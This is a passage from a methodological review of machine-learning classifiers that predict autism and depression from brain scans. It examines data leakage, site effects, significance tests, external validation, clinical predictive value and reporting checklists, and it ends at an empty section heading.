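Dong, Batalle and Deprez (2024), in *Reproducible comparison and interpretation of machine learning classifiers to predict autism*, rebuilt models with very different published scores and tested them on the same 870 people. The paper seems to be an earlier version of the 2025 comparison of classifiers, which uses the same sample. They split the people into five folds with the same mix of sites and diagnoses, and chose model settings on validation data. The table shows results for functional and anatomical scans combined. The last column gives the scores when five copies of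 each model, trained on different parts of the training data, vote on each test subject.

| Model | Accuracy in the original paper | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy, one model | Test accuracy, five copies voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | – | 69.9% | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Plain neural network | – | 71.3% | 66.7% | 70.6% |
| Autoencoder with neural network | 85% | 70.9% | 64.5% | 69.8% |
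| Graph network linking people from the same site | 70.4% | 73.1% | 67.5% | 72.2% |
| Graph network that learns links between people | 81% | 69.9% | 66.2% | 69.2% |

The two models with published accuracies above 80% scored 12 to 15 points lower in this test, even with voting. The choice of people can't explain the drop for the graph network, which had scored 81%, because its developers used the same group as Dong and colleagues plus one person, 871 in all. But Dong and colleagues changed how that network uses its links, and they had to work out the autoencoder's settings themselves because the original paper left them out. Their versions of the models may have been weaker, which would explain some of the drop.

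Validation accuracy averaged 4.5 points higher than test accuracy because the team had chosen each model's settings to do well on the validation participants. A team that tuned on its test set would report an inflated accuracy for the same reason.

The differences between the five model types were not statistically significant. The support vector machine reached 70.6% when the team added age, sex, IQ and measures of scan quality. The abstract lists the best accuracy, 72.2%, with an AUC of 0.78, but these figures come from models that used different sets of measurements. The model with 72.2% accuracy had an AUC of 0.774, and the one with an AUC of 0.780 was 71.3% accurate.

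Dong and colleagues reduced the 19,900 connections to 4,000 with a method that uses the diagnoses, and they do not make clear whether they repeated this step inside each training fold. If they did not, information about the test subjects' diagnoses could have leaked into training and raised all the scores, possibly by a lot. But single models trained on functional scans alone reached only 65 to 67%, similar to the results of careful studies elsewhere.

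By these results, accuracy has risen by a few points since 2017. Abraham and colleagues had already reached 67% on 871 people with linear classifiers, and Dong and colleagues list a 2018 neural network that reached 70% on 1,035 people. The best figures under a common protocol are now 72.2% on the 871 and 71.8% on the 1,035. The rise from 70% to 71.8% is little more than one standard error for 1,035 people, so it could be chance. New designs don't explain much of it, because logistic regression reaches 71.3%. Voting helped more, adding 3.8 points on average in Dong and colleagues' tests.

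There is less evidence on depression. El Gazzar and colleagues reached a best balanced accuracy of 63.2% on REST-meta-MDD. The 18 existing methods later tested for CORE, on a different selection of sites, averaged about 56%. Neither figure suggests that the highest achievable accuracy is rising.

### Models pretrained on other scans

If small samples hold complex models back, foundation models might help, because they can learn from many unlabelled scans before anyone trains a classifier on their output. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (Ye, Pan and colleagues, 2026) assembled scans from more than 200 datasets and trained networks of about 2 to 92 million parameters on 2,585 to 63,401 recordings. It then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its output for each of 12 tasks, including identifying which of 871 people from ABIDE had autism.

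The pretraining data included ABIDE, but the team excluded everyone in the validation and test groups. Including them would probably have leaked little information, because pretraining uses no diagnoses, although a network with millions of parameters may represent people in its pretraining data better than people who are not.

Larger networks gained more from extra recordings than smaller ones, and for most tasks extra recordings were a better use of computing power than a larger network. Ye and colleagues used scores on ABIDE and three other collections to choose the size and training time of their two final models. They fixed those choices before looking at results on datasets outside the pretraining pool, such as ADHD-200, where the two models had the highest average score among the pretrained models compared. The ABIDE scores are less independent because they helped determine those choices.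 The 12 tasks did not include REST-meta-MDD.

*Brain-DiT* (2026) presents another pretrained model and also reports that it outperforms rival models, both inside and outside its pretraining data. For diagnosis, the most informative comparison would be with logistic regression on ordinary connectivity. Ye and colleagues' test ends with a linear classifier, so that comparison would show directly whether the pretrained description of a scan is better than a table of correlations. The autism test group has only about 174 people, however, so a lead of a few points could be due to chance.

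### When is one model better than another?

Papers often support a new model's lead with a t-test on cross-validation scores. Kan and colleagues, for example, report p-values below 0.03 for their transformer's lead over every rival. In *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues showed how easily such tests mislead. They trained a logistic regression and made two versions of it, one by adding a set of random numbers to its weights and the other by subtracting the same numbers. Neither version has a built-in advantage, so a sound test should give much the same result regardless of the cross-validation setup. In a sex-classification task, repeating the cross-validation ten times instead of once raised the share of "significant" differences by 49 percentage points on average.

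The cause is that the scores are not independent. Suppose a team runs ten-fold cross-validation ten times with new random folds. It gets 100 differences in accuracy between two models, with an average of one point and a standard deviation of three. The ordinary t-test computes

t = average difference / (standard deviation × √(1/J))

where J is the number of differences. Here t is 1/(3 × 0.1) = 3.3, which gives p ≈ 0.001. But all 100 differences come from the same people, and the team could make t as large as it liked by running more rounds. A common correction replaces 1/J with 1/J + (test people/training people), which in this case is 1/100 + 1/9. Then t falls to 0.96 and p rises to about 0.34.

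The correction is also necessary with ten random splits. In Wang, Lyu and colleagues' design, the ten test groups overlap and together include only about two-thirds of the 1,035 people. The correction would increase the standard error of a difference between two models by half.

Even with the correction, Jafrasteh and colleagues found that more folds and more rounds tended to produce more significant results. They recommend two tests that use each person's prediction once, and whose results depended less on the number of folds. DeLong's test compares two AUCs. McNemar's test looks only at the people whom exactly one of the two models labels correctly. If the first model alone is right about *b* people and the second alone about *c*, the test statistic is

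(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose two models disagree about 310 of 1,035 people, and the first is right about 170 of them. The statistic is 30²/310 = 2.9, so a lead of 2.9 percentage points is not significant. The first model would need a lead of about 3.4 points.

Jafrasteh and colleagues also suggest setting a minimum worthwhile gain, such as five points of accuracy. By that standard, SPD-MetaFormer's 0.6-point lead over logistic regression is too small to matter, but the graph convolutional network's 7.4-point deficit in the same comparison is large enough to matter.

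In Jafrasteh and colleagues' study, logistic regression scored 79% on 600 people from ABIDE, almost eight points more than in Wang, Lyu and colleagues' test, and the reason is unclear. Jafrasteh and colleagues added age and sex and compressed the data to 256 principal components, which they apparently computed from everyone, including the people used for testing. Neither step seems likely to add eight points. They ask readers to treat the accuracies with caution, and their argument about significance tests does not depend on these figures.

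### Shared splits and new hospitals

Identical splits make a ranking fair, but they usually mix sites. Kan and colleagues, Dong and colleagues, and Wang, Lyu and colleagues all deliberately divided each site's data between the training and test groups. Kan and colleagues did so because random splits had given unstable training and a large gap between validation and test scores. Mixing sites makes comparisons more stable, but no model is tested on a site missing from its training data.

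*It's the Geometry, Not the Model* trained a linear classifier on half of the people at each of the six largest ABIDE sites. It then altered the other half's data by rotating the main patterns along which people differ, while keeping the averages and the overall amount of variation the same. The AUC fell from about 0.63 to 0.53 as the rotation increased to 90 degrees. Rotating only the direction that separates autistic people from controls lowered the AUC by a similar amount, whereas an equally large change in an unrelated direction lowered it by just 0.003. The experiment covered only six sites, and real hospitals don't differ by neat rotations. But these patterns overlap only weakly between ABIDE sites, so the model that ranks first on shared splits may not be the best choice for a hospital that supplied no training data.

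## How well do classifiers do on cohorts that played no part in building them?

Scores usually fall when researchers test a finished classifier on an independent cohort, whose scans tend to come from different scanners and often from another country. It is tempting to read the whole fall as proof that the original figure was too high, but two things contribute to it:

drop = inflation + cohort difference

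The drop from a classifier's reported score to its score on a new cohort has two parts. Inflation is the gap between the reported score and the score the classifier would get on new people from the original hospitals. The cohort difference is the gap between that score and the score on the new cohort. It can be large even if nobody made a mistake, for example because the new patients are older or less ill. An external test alone measures only the total drop. To separate the two parts, researchers also need to test the classifier on new people from the original hospitals, and few projects have done this.

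### An autism competition with sealed data

The Imaging-Psychiatry Challenge (IMPAC) of 2018 came close to providing that measurement. Traut, Heuer and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge*, describe how the organisers released scans and diagnoses for 1,150 people and kept 967 others on their own server. Competitors submitted code, which the server trained on the public data. After the deadline it scored one entry per competitor on the sealed data, and the ten best won money. The challenge attracted 146 competitors, and 61 teams made 589 submissions. (The paper's methods section puts the number at about 720.)

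The ten best models combined reached an AUC of 0.80 on the sealed data. With a lenient threshold, they would flag 88% of autistic people and half of the controls, and with a strict one, 25% of autistic people and 3% of controls.

During the competition, entrants could see their cross-validated scores on the public data, and those scores kept rising without a comparable rise on the sealed data. Models with a public AUC between 0.6 and 0.8 did about equally well on both sets. Those above 0.8 did not keep their advantage on the sealed data, and deep-learning entries dropped the most. Most of the sealed participants came from the same ABIDE collections as the public ones, so the gap arose mainly because tuning inflated the public scores, even though entrants had a strong incentive to avoid this.

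The best submission reached an AUC of 0.799, only slightly above the 0.790 that a simple logistic regression achieved with a 249-region atlas. The organisers had supplied this regression as a starting kit with a 39-region atlas, which gave an AUC of 0.716.

At least 720 of the 967 sealed participants came from ABIDE, whose diagnoses are public, so the test set was not fully sealed. The organisers added the rest from the Robert Debré Hospital in Paris as an unseen site, but forgot to remove 56 participants who were also in ABIDE II. They corrected this for the published analysis to avoid inflating the score. If the public data included any of those 56, though, the Paris hospital was not entirely new to the models. The median AUC was 0.81 on the Paris participants and 0.77 on the others.

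After the challenge, Traut and colleagues tested the combined model on 628 people from EU-AIMS, a European autism project, and the AUC was 0.72. The fall of 0.08 is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The models ranked in roughly the same order as on the sealed data, which suggests that the new cohort was harder for all of them. Traut and colleagues suspect that IQ is the reason. From their table of participants, we can calculate how well IQ or sex would predict the diagnosis without any scan (the IQ figures assume bell-shaped distributions).

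| | Public data | Sealed data | EU-AIMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC from sex alone | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| AUC from IQ alone | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| AUC of the ten best models combined | – | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Sex and IQ were weaker clues to diagnosis in EU-AIMS, so a model that had partly learned to recognise signs of them in the scans would score lower there. Nobody has measured how much of the 0.08 drop this explains.

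### An external test on the same people

Mellema, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible neuroimaging features for diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder with machine learning*, appear to have avoided such a drop in performance. They trained 12 types of model on 915 IMPAC participants. The best, a plain neural network, had an AUC of 0.80 on IMPAC test data. Without any adjustment, it reached 0.86 on ABIDE I and 0.79 on ABIDE II, which they describe as external datasets.

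IMPAC's public data are a subset of ABIDE I and II, so ABIDE is not an external test set for a classifier trained on them. Mellema and colleagues trained on 732 people, 80% of their IMPAC participants, and tested on 1,806 people from both ABIDE releases. If all 732 were in the test set, about 41% of the test subjects were also training subjects. By the rule of thumb from Ubaida and colleagues' graph network, an overlap of that size would add about 12 points of accuracy. Mellema and colleagues' network may have memorised less than the graph network did, so the true effect is uncertain.

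The overlap would also explain why the network did better on ABIDE I than on its own test set. Mellema and colleagues suggest that the autistic participants in ABIDE I may differ more clearly from controls, or that the sex ratio matters, because they list IMPAC as 50% female and ABIDE I as 15%. The sex ratio cannot be the reason, because the public IMPAC data include only 230 women and girls, according to Traut and colleagues, which is too few to make up half of 915 people.

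The 0.80 on IMPAC itself also needs some caution, because it comes from 183 test subjects, which gives a standard error of about 0.03, and is the highest test score among 180 combinations of model and input. Mellema and colleagues also found that neural networks beat linear models, whose best AUC was 0.70, whereas linear models did best on IMPAC's sealed data. They published their code and trained models, so anyone could remove the shared participants and rerun the external test.

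### Two depression collections that barely transfer

The largest test of this kind for depression used two collections with no such overlap: REST-meta-MDD, with 2,338 people from 25 Chinese cohorts, and PsyMRI, with 1,039 people from 23 cohorts around the world. The researchers trained a linear support vector machine, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, and a graph network on connectivity between 112 brain regions, using equal numbers of patients and controls.

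In five-fold cross-validation, balanced accuracy averaged 61% (57% to 63%, depending on the model and collection). Accuracy was about the same whether or not the patients were taking medication, and ComBat made little difference. The researchers then trained the models on one collection and tested them on the other.

| Trained on | Tested on | Graph network | Linear support vector machine | Support vector machine, curved boundary |
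|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsyMRI | REST-meta-MDD | 54.2% | 55.7% | 53.1% |
| REST-meta-MDD | PsyMRI | 56.4% | 54.8% | 56.1% |

With this many people, even 54% is clearly above chance, but the classifiers lost about half of their advantage over guessing. The graph network's result also benefited somewhat because the researchers chose its final version using 20% of the test collection.

The researchers attribute the low accuracy mainly to how much depression varies between patients. Two patients with the diagnosis may share as little as one symptom, and pooling many hospitals brings in more kinds of patient. As support, they trained the same models to recognise sex, which has no such ambiguity. Accuracy was 65% to 71% in the two depression collections, so the scans and methods could detect a difference when there was one. They think their 61% may be a lower bound on the accuracy possible with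 a more uniform sample.

The sex comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because sex may have a stronger effect on connectivity than depression does, and a uniformly weak effect of depression would produce the same pattern as a varied one. Sex classification also reached 73% in ABIDE and 81% in UK Biobank, where all sites follow one scanning protocol. Mixed protocols may therefore lower scores by several points even when the label is not in dispute, though the UK Biobank participants differ in other ways too.

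Clinical variety is also a poor explanation for the extra loss between collections, since each collection is already varied. Three other differences separate the two collections completely. The REST-meta-MDD participants are Chinese, while the researchers describe the PsyMRI cohorts as European. The scanning protocols differ, and the PsyMRI team processed all its scans centrally and with different software. Processing would be the easiest of the three to rule out if outsiders had the raw REST-meta-MDD scans. Training a sex classifier on one collection and testing it on the other would also help, because a similar loss would point to scanners, software or ancestry rather than the illness.

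The transferred models failed because what they had learned was partly specific to the collection they were trained on, not because the new people were unusually hard to classify. Models trained within a collection classified its members with about 61% accuracy, and training on both collections together gave similar results.

Accuracy at individual sites ranged from 48% to 87%. Much of that spread would occur by chance, since accuracy measured on a typical PsyMRI cohort of about 45 people has a standard error of about seven points.

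### A depression marker at new hospitals

A Japanese programme reports much better transfer. In *Generalizable brain network markers of major depressive disorder across multiple imaging sites*, Yamashita, Sakai and colleagues (2020) trained a sparse logistic regression, which gives most connections a weight of zero, on 713 people from four sites and applied it unchanged to 521 people from five other sites. The abstract gives the accuracy on the new people as approximately 70%, but the text gives 66%, which matches the accuracy calculated from the reported sensitivity (72%), specificity (61%) and group sizes.

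| Test of the marker | People | Always guessing the larger group | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation on the four training sites | 713 | 79% | 66% | 68.5% | 0.74 |
| Five other sites | 521 | 55% | 66% | 66.5% | 0.74 |
| Later test in Hiroshima (2023) | 76 | 57% | 69.7% | 69.4% | – |

The AUC did not fall, but the five sites were closer to the training sites than PsyMRI was to REST-meta-MDD. Four were in Japan, three of them in Hiroshima, and one of the training sites also belonged to Hiroshima University. The fifth was a public dataset of 72 people from outside Japan.

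The correction for site effects is a more serious problem. For the training data, the team estimated each scanner's bias from scans of travelling subjects and subtracted only that bias. It had no such scans for the new sites, so it ran ComBat on the validation data, with age, sex, handedness, symptom score and diagnosis as protected covariates. The correction therefore used the test subjects' scans and diagnoses, causing the label leak described earlier.

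How much this raised the score is unclear. Harmonising the validation data significantly improved the marker's performance, but either a leak or the proper removal of scanner effects could explain that. The team's significance test cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it shuffled the diagnoses only in the training data, not in the validation data before ComBat. In the dementia and sepsis tests by Nieto and colleagues, a leak of this kind added about 0.03 to the AUC.

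Later work gives some reassurance. Okada, Yoshioka and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of the brain network marker of major depressive disorder*, applied the marker to 43 new patients and to new scans of 33 controls from their earlier study. The marker labelled 53 of the 76 people correctly (69.7%, with a 95% margin of error of about ten points). The controls were scanned twice, about a year apart, and the intraclass correlation of their scores was 0.45. This means that less than half of the variation in their scores came from stable differences between people, though the confidence interval is wide (0.13 to 0.68).

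Yamashita and colleagues argue that the marker could be more consistent than clinicians, whose agreement on depression diagnoses was poor in field trials (kappa 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But they note that an experienced clinician can tell a depressed person from a healthy one fairly easily, and this is the only task the marker learned. Telling depression from other disorders is harder, and the marker labelled 76% of patients with schizophrenia as depressed.

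*Examining the usefulness of the brain network marker program using fMRI* is the protocol for a trial that the same group has planned to support the marker's use as a medical device. The trial has 50 patients and 50 controls, all scanned after the marker was complete. Its entry in Japan's registry of clinical trials, *Clinical study of patients with major depressive disorder and healthy participants* (jRCT, 2022), lists the AUC as the main outcome. The entry was last changed in November 2024 and gives no results. If the true AUC is 0.74, a trial of this size will measure it to within about 0.10. The trial excludes people recently treated for an anxiety disorder and people with a personality disorder, so its patients may be easier to tell apart from healthy people than patients in an ordinary clinic.

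Yamashita, Itahashi and Sakai (2026) examined the connections behind the marker by running the same sparse method separately on the original training data and on a validation set of 185 patients and 340 controls. It chose 25 connections in the training data and 65 in the validation data, with none in common. The 25 original connections differed between patients and controls by an average of 0.53 standard deviations in the training data, but only 0.25 in the validation data. The way the method selects connections inflated the difference in the training data.

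Accuracy did not fall in the same way because cross-validation had already tested the classifier on people whose data were not used to choose its connections. The AUC on the validation set was 0.76. Choosing connections by principal components instead gave much more stable lists, of 78 and 65 connections with 20 in common, but predicted no better, with an AUC of 0.75. A marker can therefore work in new people even when the list of brain connections published with it is not reproduced.

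### Did held-out sites predict the external score?

In *An objective quantitative diagnosis of depression*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used one graph network design for mixed-site, leave-site-out and external tests. The network combines functional scans, anatomical scans and personal details such as age and education. They developed it on REST-meta-MDD and the Japanese SRPBS collection, then trained it on both and tested it on two other cohorts.

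| Test | People tested | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation, SRPBS | 457 | 0.806 |
| Held-out sites, SRPBS | 457 | 0.733 |
| Held-out sites, REST-meta-MDD | 1,570 | 0.756 |
| Anding Hospital, Beijing | 373 | 0.729 |
| Public dataset from Russia | 42 | 0.703 |

The held-out-site scores predicted the external scores well, while the ten-fold score was about 0.08 to 0.10 too high. The abstract gives the ten-fold accuracy on SRPBS, 78.75%, as if it applied to all the cohorts from China, Japan and Russia, but accuracy on the two external cohorts was 70% and 69%.

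Competing graph networks scored below 60% accuracy on the Anding patients. Liu and colleagues had designed parts of their own model to counter site effects, so this is partly a comparison of how well each method handles new scanners. The Russian result is based on 29 correct labels out of 42. The 21 controls in that cohort also match the controls in Yamashita and colleagues' fifth validation site, a public dataset, in number, sex and average age, so even external cohorts are now being reused.

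### Separating inflation from a difference between cohorts

The most direct way to separate the causes of the drop in performance is to test one finished classifier on two new cohorts, one similar to the training data and one very different. *Generalizable neuromarker for autism spectrum disorder across imaging sites and developmental stages* does this with a classifier trained on 730 Japanese adults, 180 of them autistic.

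| Cohort | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese adults, training cohort | 76% | 0.84 |
| Japanese adults, newly collected | 78% | 0.81 |
| ABIDE adults | 62% | 0.70 |

The AUC fell by 0.14 between the training cohort and ABIDE, but by only 0.03 between the training cohort and the new Japanese adults. Apart from sampling error, the other 0.11 comes from differences between the Japanese and ABIDE cohorts. Without the new Japanese cohort, a sceptic could have blamed the entire fall on an inflated training AUC.

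Comparing accuracy with the AUC can narrow down the kind of difference. A uniform shift in everyone's scores would lower accuracy but leave the AUC unchanged. If patients' and controls' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.70 allows a balanced accuracy of at most about 64.5%. The classifier reached 62.5% on the ABIDE adults, so a better threshold could have recovered only about two points. Most of the loss came from ranking people less well. Score shifts that vary between ABIDE's sites could still have contributed if the AUC was calculated on all sites together.

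Another approach is to match the new cohort more closely to the training population. *A small number of abnormal brain connections predicts adult autism spectrum disorder* tested an earlier Japanese classifier, without retuning, on 44 autistic adults from seven ABIDE sites and 44 controls with similar demographics. Accuracy was 75% and the AUC 0.76. That accuracy is 13 points above the 62% that a different classifier reached on the wider group of ABIDE adults. The matching can't be credited with the whole difference, because the classifiers differ and an accuracy measured on 88 people has a standard error of almost five points. A fair comparison would run one classifier on both the matched and the unmatched adults.

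Researchers can also estimate the bias of a new hospital's scanner from healthy people scanned there, without needing any patient's diagnosis. *Enhancing Multi-Center Generalization of Machine Learning-Based Depression Diagnosis From Resting-State fMRI* (2020) tried this with a classifier that had reached 73.3% accuracy in leave-one-out cross-validation. At an independent Japanese site, the uncorrected classifier seemed to respond to the site rather than the illness. The researchers then used some of the site's controls to regress out site, age and sex, and tested the classifier on the remaining people. The bias shrank, but accuracy was only 54.7%, so correcting the scanner's average effect was not enough.

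Accuracy at that site rose to 71.9% when the researchers trained and tested the classifier only on melancholic depression, a severe and fairly uniform subtype. This fits the view that clinical variety limits accuracy, and tests it more directly than comparing depression with sex. The evidence is thin because the restriction left fewer people, and the researchers accept that overfitting may have played a part. A stronger test would fix the melancholic classifier in advance and score it at several new hospitals, alongside one trained on the same number of patients with all types of depression.

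## How can a reader tell whether a reported accuracy will hold?

Few papers on classifiers test the model on independent data, which is the most direct way to check whether its score will hold. Gallitto, Englert and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of machine learning models*, put the share of predictive modelling studies that do this at around 10%. For the rest, a reader has to judge the score from the paper's own description, which contains some sign of most of the faults that raise scores.

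### Eight checks, in order

The checks follow the order of a study, so a team can also use them to plan one.

1. Whom did the team include, and why? A reader should be able to get from the size of the public collection to the size of the sample, using exclusion rules that another team could apply. The warning sign is an unusual sample size without such rules. Reasonable exclusions still narrow the claim. Kassraian-Fard and colleagues left out women, people over 40 and people with an IQ below 80, then matched the groups on age, IQ and head movement. This removed several shortcuts, but their result applies only to men like those who remained.

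2. What share of the people at each site are patients? The paper needs a count of patients and controls for every site, made after the exclusions. It is a bad sign if the paper gives only totals, or if a site has lost one of its groups entirely, as three sites had in Luo and colleagues' depression sample.

3. How well do the site label alone, and age, sex and IQ alone, predict the diagnosis? The team should score both baselines on the same folds as the classifier. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) recommends a similar check for public brain-tumour scans, a classifier that uses only the image file's header, and notes that it takes minutes. Readers should be wary if every rival in the comparison is a neural network, or if the model's inputs include IQ and the paper gives no score for IQ alone.

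4. On whose data did the team fit each step? This covers harmonisation, scaling, principal components, the choice of connections and the regression of confounds. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which describes a platform for analysing brain scans, lists the people used to fit each of these steps, along with a record of the folds, as the evidence needed to detect leakage. The warning sign is a methods section in which any of these steps comes before the split, especially a step that uses the diagnoses.

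5. How did the team choose the settings, including the training length and the random seed? The paper should name the people on whom it compared the options. Phrases such as "best epoch" with no mention of a validation set suggest that they were the test subjects. Leaving sites out afterwards does not repair this. In *A Dual-Stream Transformer with Self-Supervised Contrastive Training*, an autism study, the leave-site-out test at 19 sites starts from an "optimal configuration" that the team had already chosen, possibly by comparing options on people from those sites.

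6. Do mixed-site and leave-site-out scores appear side by side, with a result for each site? *Relationship between cognitive abilities and mental health* is a good model. The researchers held out each of 21 sites in turn, chose settings by ten-fold cross-validation within the other 20, and added an ordinary nested cross-validation because some sites were small. A lone average is a warning sign, particularly if the paper doesn't explain whether large sites count for more. Long and colleagues weighted each site by its size and said so.

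7. Did the team freeze the model before testing it on an independent cohort? Gallitto and colleagues propose that researchers publicly deposit the finished model, with all its weights and processing steps, before they collect the test data. Warning signs are an "external" cohort that shares people with the training data, retraining on the new cohort, and a site correction that uses the new cohort's diagnoses.

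8. How many things did the team try? The count includes models, atlases, subsets of people, splits and significance tests. Jafrasteh and colleagues compared five ordinary classifiers in pairs, using 25 cross-validation setups and four significance tests, which gave 100 comparisons per pair. On their largest dataset, every pair differed significantly in at least one comparison and no pair did in all 100. A team that ran them all could therefore report almost any conclusion. The warning sign is a very specific design, such as 37 hidden units and a correlation cut-off of 0.43, with no account of the alternatives.

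### One paper, audited

In a hypothetical paper, a team trains a neural network on connectivity tables from the usual 871 ABIDE participants and reports 78% accuracy. The team runs ComBat on all the participants' data, then randomly divides the participants into ten folds. In each round, it trains for 100 epochs and keeps the model from the epoch with the highest accuracy on the test fold. The paper compares the 78% with published scores for competing models. It reports no results by site and doesn't test the model on a second cohort.

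The paper passes some of the checks, but its other features are more worrying. It uses a standard sample, and predicting diagnosis from the site label alone gives only about 55% accuracy on ABIDE, so differences between sites in the share of patients cannot explain the score.

| Feature | What it could have added | What the paper leaves unknown | Rerun that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best epoch in each fold | About 6 points if the epochs' scores correlate at 0.8, and 13 if they are independent | How closely the epochs' scores moved together | Choose the epoch on people held back from the training data |
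| ComBat on everyone | Almost nothing if diagnosis was unprotected, and possibly many points if it was protected | Which variables the team protected | Fit ComBat on the training folds, without diagnosis |
| Random folds | Nothing for use at the same hospitals, and probably a few points at most for use at new ones | The score at each site | Leave out whole sites, with nested choice of settings |
| No count of alternatives | Unknown | How many designs the team dropped | Test the frozen model on new people |

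Subtracting six points from 78% leaves 72%, about the best any model has reached on these people under a common protocol. The choice of epoch could therefore account for the paper's whole lead. It may not have, because in Roth's tables of ordinary data, choosing when to stop training added less than one point of AUC. The possible gains also can't simply be added together, because a leak that already makes most test subjects easy to classify leaves less to gain from choosing the epoch.

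The team should correct the faults separately. Four runs, combining the original or corrected ComBat fit with the original or corrected choice of epoch, would show the size of each effect and whether they interact. Shuffling the diagnoses within each site before running ComBat would also reveal a leak, but choosing the best epoch raises even a guessing classifier's score, so the original procedure would still score about 60% on shuffled diagnoses if ComBat leaked nothing. To test ComBat alone, the team should fix the number of epochs in advance.

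Rerunning the analysis on the same 871 people can't show whether the design works better on ABIDE than it would on other data. To find out, the team would have to freeze the model and test it on new people. They could use ABIDE II, without its repeat scans of people already in ABIDE, if they had never used it during development.

Outsiders can do all of these checks only if the team releases its code and its list of folds. Asking later often fails. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share data on request, and 93% of them did not. ABIDE's scans are public, so missing code is the bigger obstacle there. Before publishing a surprising result, a team can have a colleague read the code or can repeat the analysis on synthetic data, as Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest.

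### How many test subjects does a claim need?

The approximate 95% interval around a score extends 1.96 standard errors to either side.

| Test subjects | 95% interval around 70% |
|---|---|
| 60 | 58% to 82% |
| 200 | 64% to 76% |
| 1,000 | 67% to 73% |

A score of 70% on 60 people is compatible with both the 67% that linear classifiers reached years ago and the invented paper's 78%. With 200 people, the interval excludes 78% but still includes 67%. Its lower end rises to 67% only with about 900 people. Far fewer are needed to show that a classifier is better than guessing. If its true accuracy is 70%, a test on about 50 people, half of them patients, has an 80% chance of showing that it beats guessing. If its true accuracy is 60%, the same chance requires about 200 people.

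Here, "test subjects" means people, not recordings. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial on test designs, give the example of 600 short EEG recordings from 30 people, which count as 30 cases if the claim is about new people. If a team cuts 60 scans into ten windows each and counts 600 test subjects, the margin of error shrinks from 12 points to 4 without any new information. Repeating the cross-validation with new random folds doesn't justify a smaller margin either, because it adds no patients. Even a correct interval reflects only the chance variation in who was in the test group. The uncertainty of a claim about new hospitals also depends on the number of sites, and Baygin and colleagues describe leave-site-out estimates as very uncertain when there are few.

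### What 70% means in a clinic

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity and a specificity of 70%, and a clinic uses it to screen 1,000 people, 3% of whom are autistic. It flags 21 of the 30 autistic people, and also 291 of the 970 others. Only 21 of the 312 flagged people, about 7%, are autistic. This share is the positive predictive value. If π is the share of autistic people among those screened, then

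positive predictive value = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

| Share who are autistic | Flagged per 1,000 | Autistic among the flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 312 | 7% |
| 30% | 420 | 50% |
| 50% | 500 | 70% |

Research samples like ABIDE are close to the last row, so this problem doesn't show up in their scores. A flagged person's 7% chance of being autistic is more than double the clinic's 3% rate before testing, but most flagged people would go through a full assessment and turn out not to be autistic. A negative result adds little, because 98.7% of the people the classifier clears are not autistic, compared with 97% before the test.

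A stricter threshold raises the share of flagged people who are autistic, but it also misses more autistic people. With such a threshold, the ten best models in the 2018 autism competition, combined, could flag 25% of autistic people and 3% of controls. At 3% prevalence, about one in five flagged people would be autistic, and the test would miss three-quarters of autistic people.

The classifier's probabilities also need correcting for prevalence. If a model trained on equal numbers of autistic and non-autistic people gives someone a 70% probability of autism, the corrected probability at 3% prevalence is again about 7%.

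The higher share of autistic people at a specialist clinic may not solve the problem, because the other patients there were also referred for some reason, often another condition. Specificity in research papers is usually measured in healthy volunteers. It could be a good deal lower among referred patients, which would also lower the 50% in the middle row.

### What the reporting guidelines ask for

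The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report about any clinical prediction model. REFORMS has 32 items and applies to any science that uses machine learning. The *RNIMP 2022 Checklist* is specific to brain imaging in psychiatry. The table compares these three checklists with the eight checks.

| Check | TRIPOD+AI | REFORMS | RNIMP 2022 |
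|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusions | Yes | Yes, with reasons | Yes |
| Patients and controls per site | Yes, where applicable | Totals only | Overall ratio |
| Site-only and demographic baselines | No | "Appropriate" baselines | No |
| Where each step was fitted | Partly | Yes, with a justification | Feature selection only |
| Choice of settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Results by site | If examined | No | No |
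| Independent cohort | Not required | Evidence of external validity | Recommended |
| Everything tried | All model-building steps | All models trained | No |

None of them specifically requires the site-only baseline or a leave-site-out test, although pooled collections are common in this field. Researchers who follow the psychiatric checklist would report a k-fold cross-validation, as the invented paper did.

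Following a reporting guideline also doesn't make a result sound. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for judging quality. The invented team could comply by reporting that it kept the best epoch on each test fold, even though the TRIPOD+AI glossary defines test data as data that played no part in choosing the model. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is the companion tool for judging the risk of bias.

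Fernandes, Dahlgreen and colleagues (2026), in an article on why psychiatric models that score well often fail in clinics, propose that psychiatric journals tie the strength of a claim to the test behind it. Internal validation would support exploratory conclusions, held-out sites would support claims about similar settings, and only a truly independent cohort would support use in clinical decisions. Under that rule, the invented team could publish its 78% but could not suggest that clinics use the classifier. For leakage, Kapoor and Narayanan propose a sheet of 21 questions on which a team must argue that each type of leak is absent. Rosenblatt and colleagues point out that outsiders will struggle to verify the answers when the data are not public.

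Some evidence suggests that checklists change behaviour. About half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, included code and data in 2018. After the organisers introduced a checklist, more than 75% did, according to Kapoor and colleagues. Norms were changing at the same time, so the checklist may not explain the whole increase. It is also easier to ask researchers for code than for a second cohort.

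### Costs and objections

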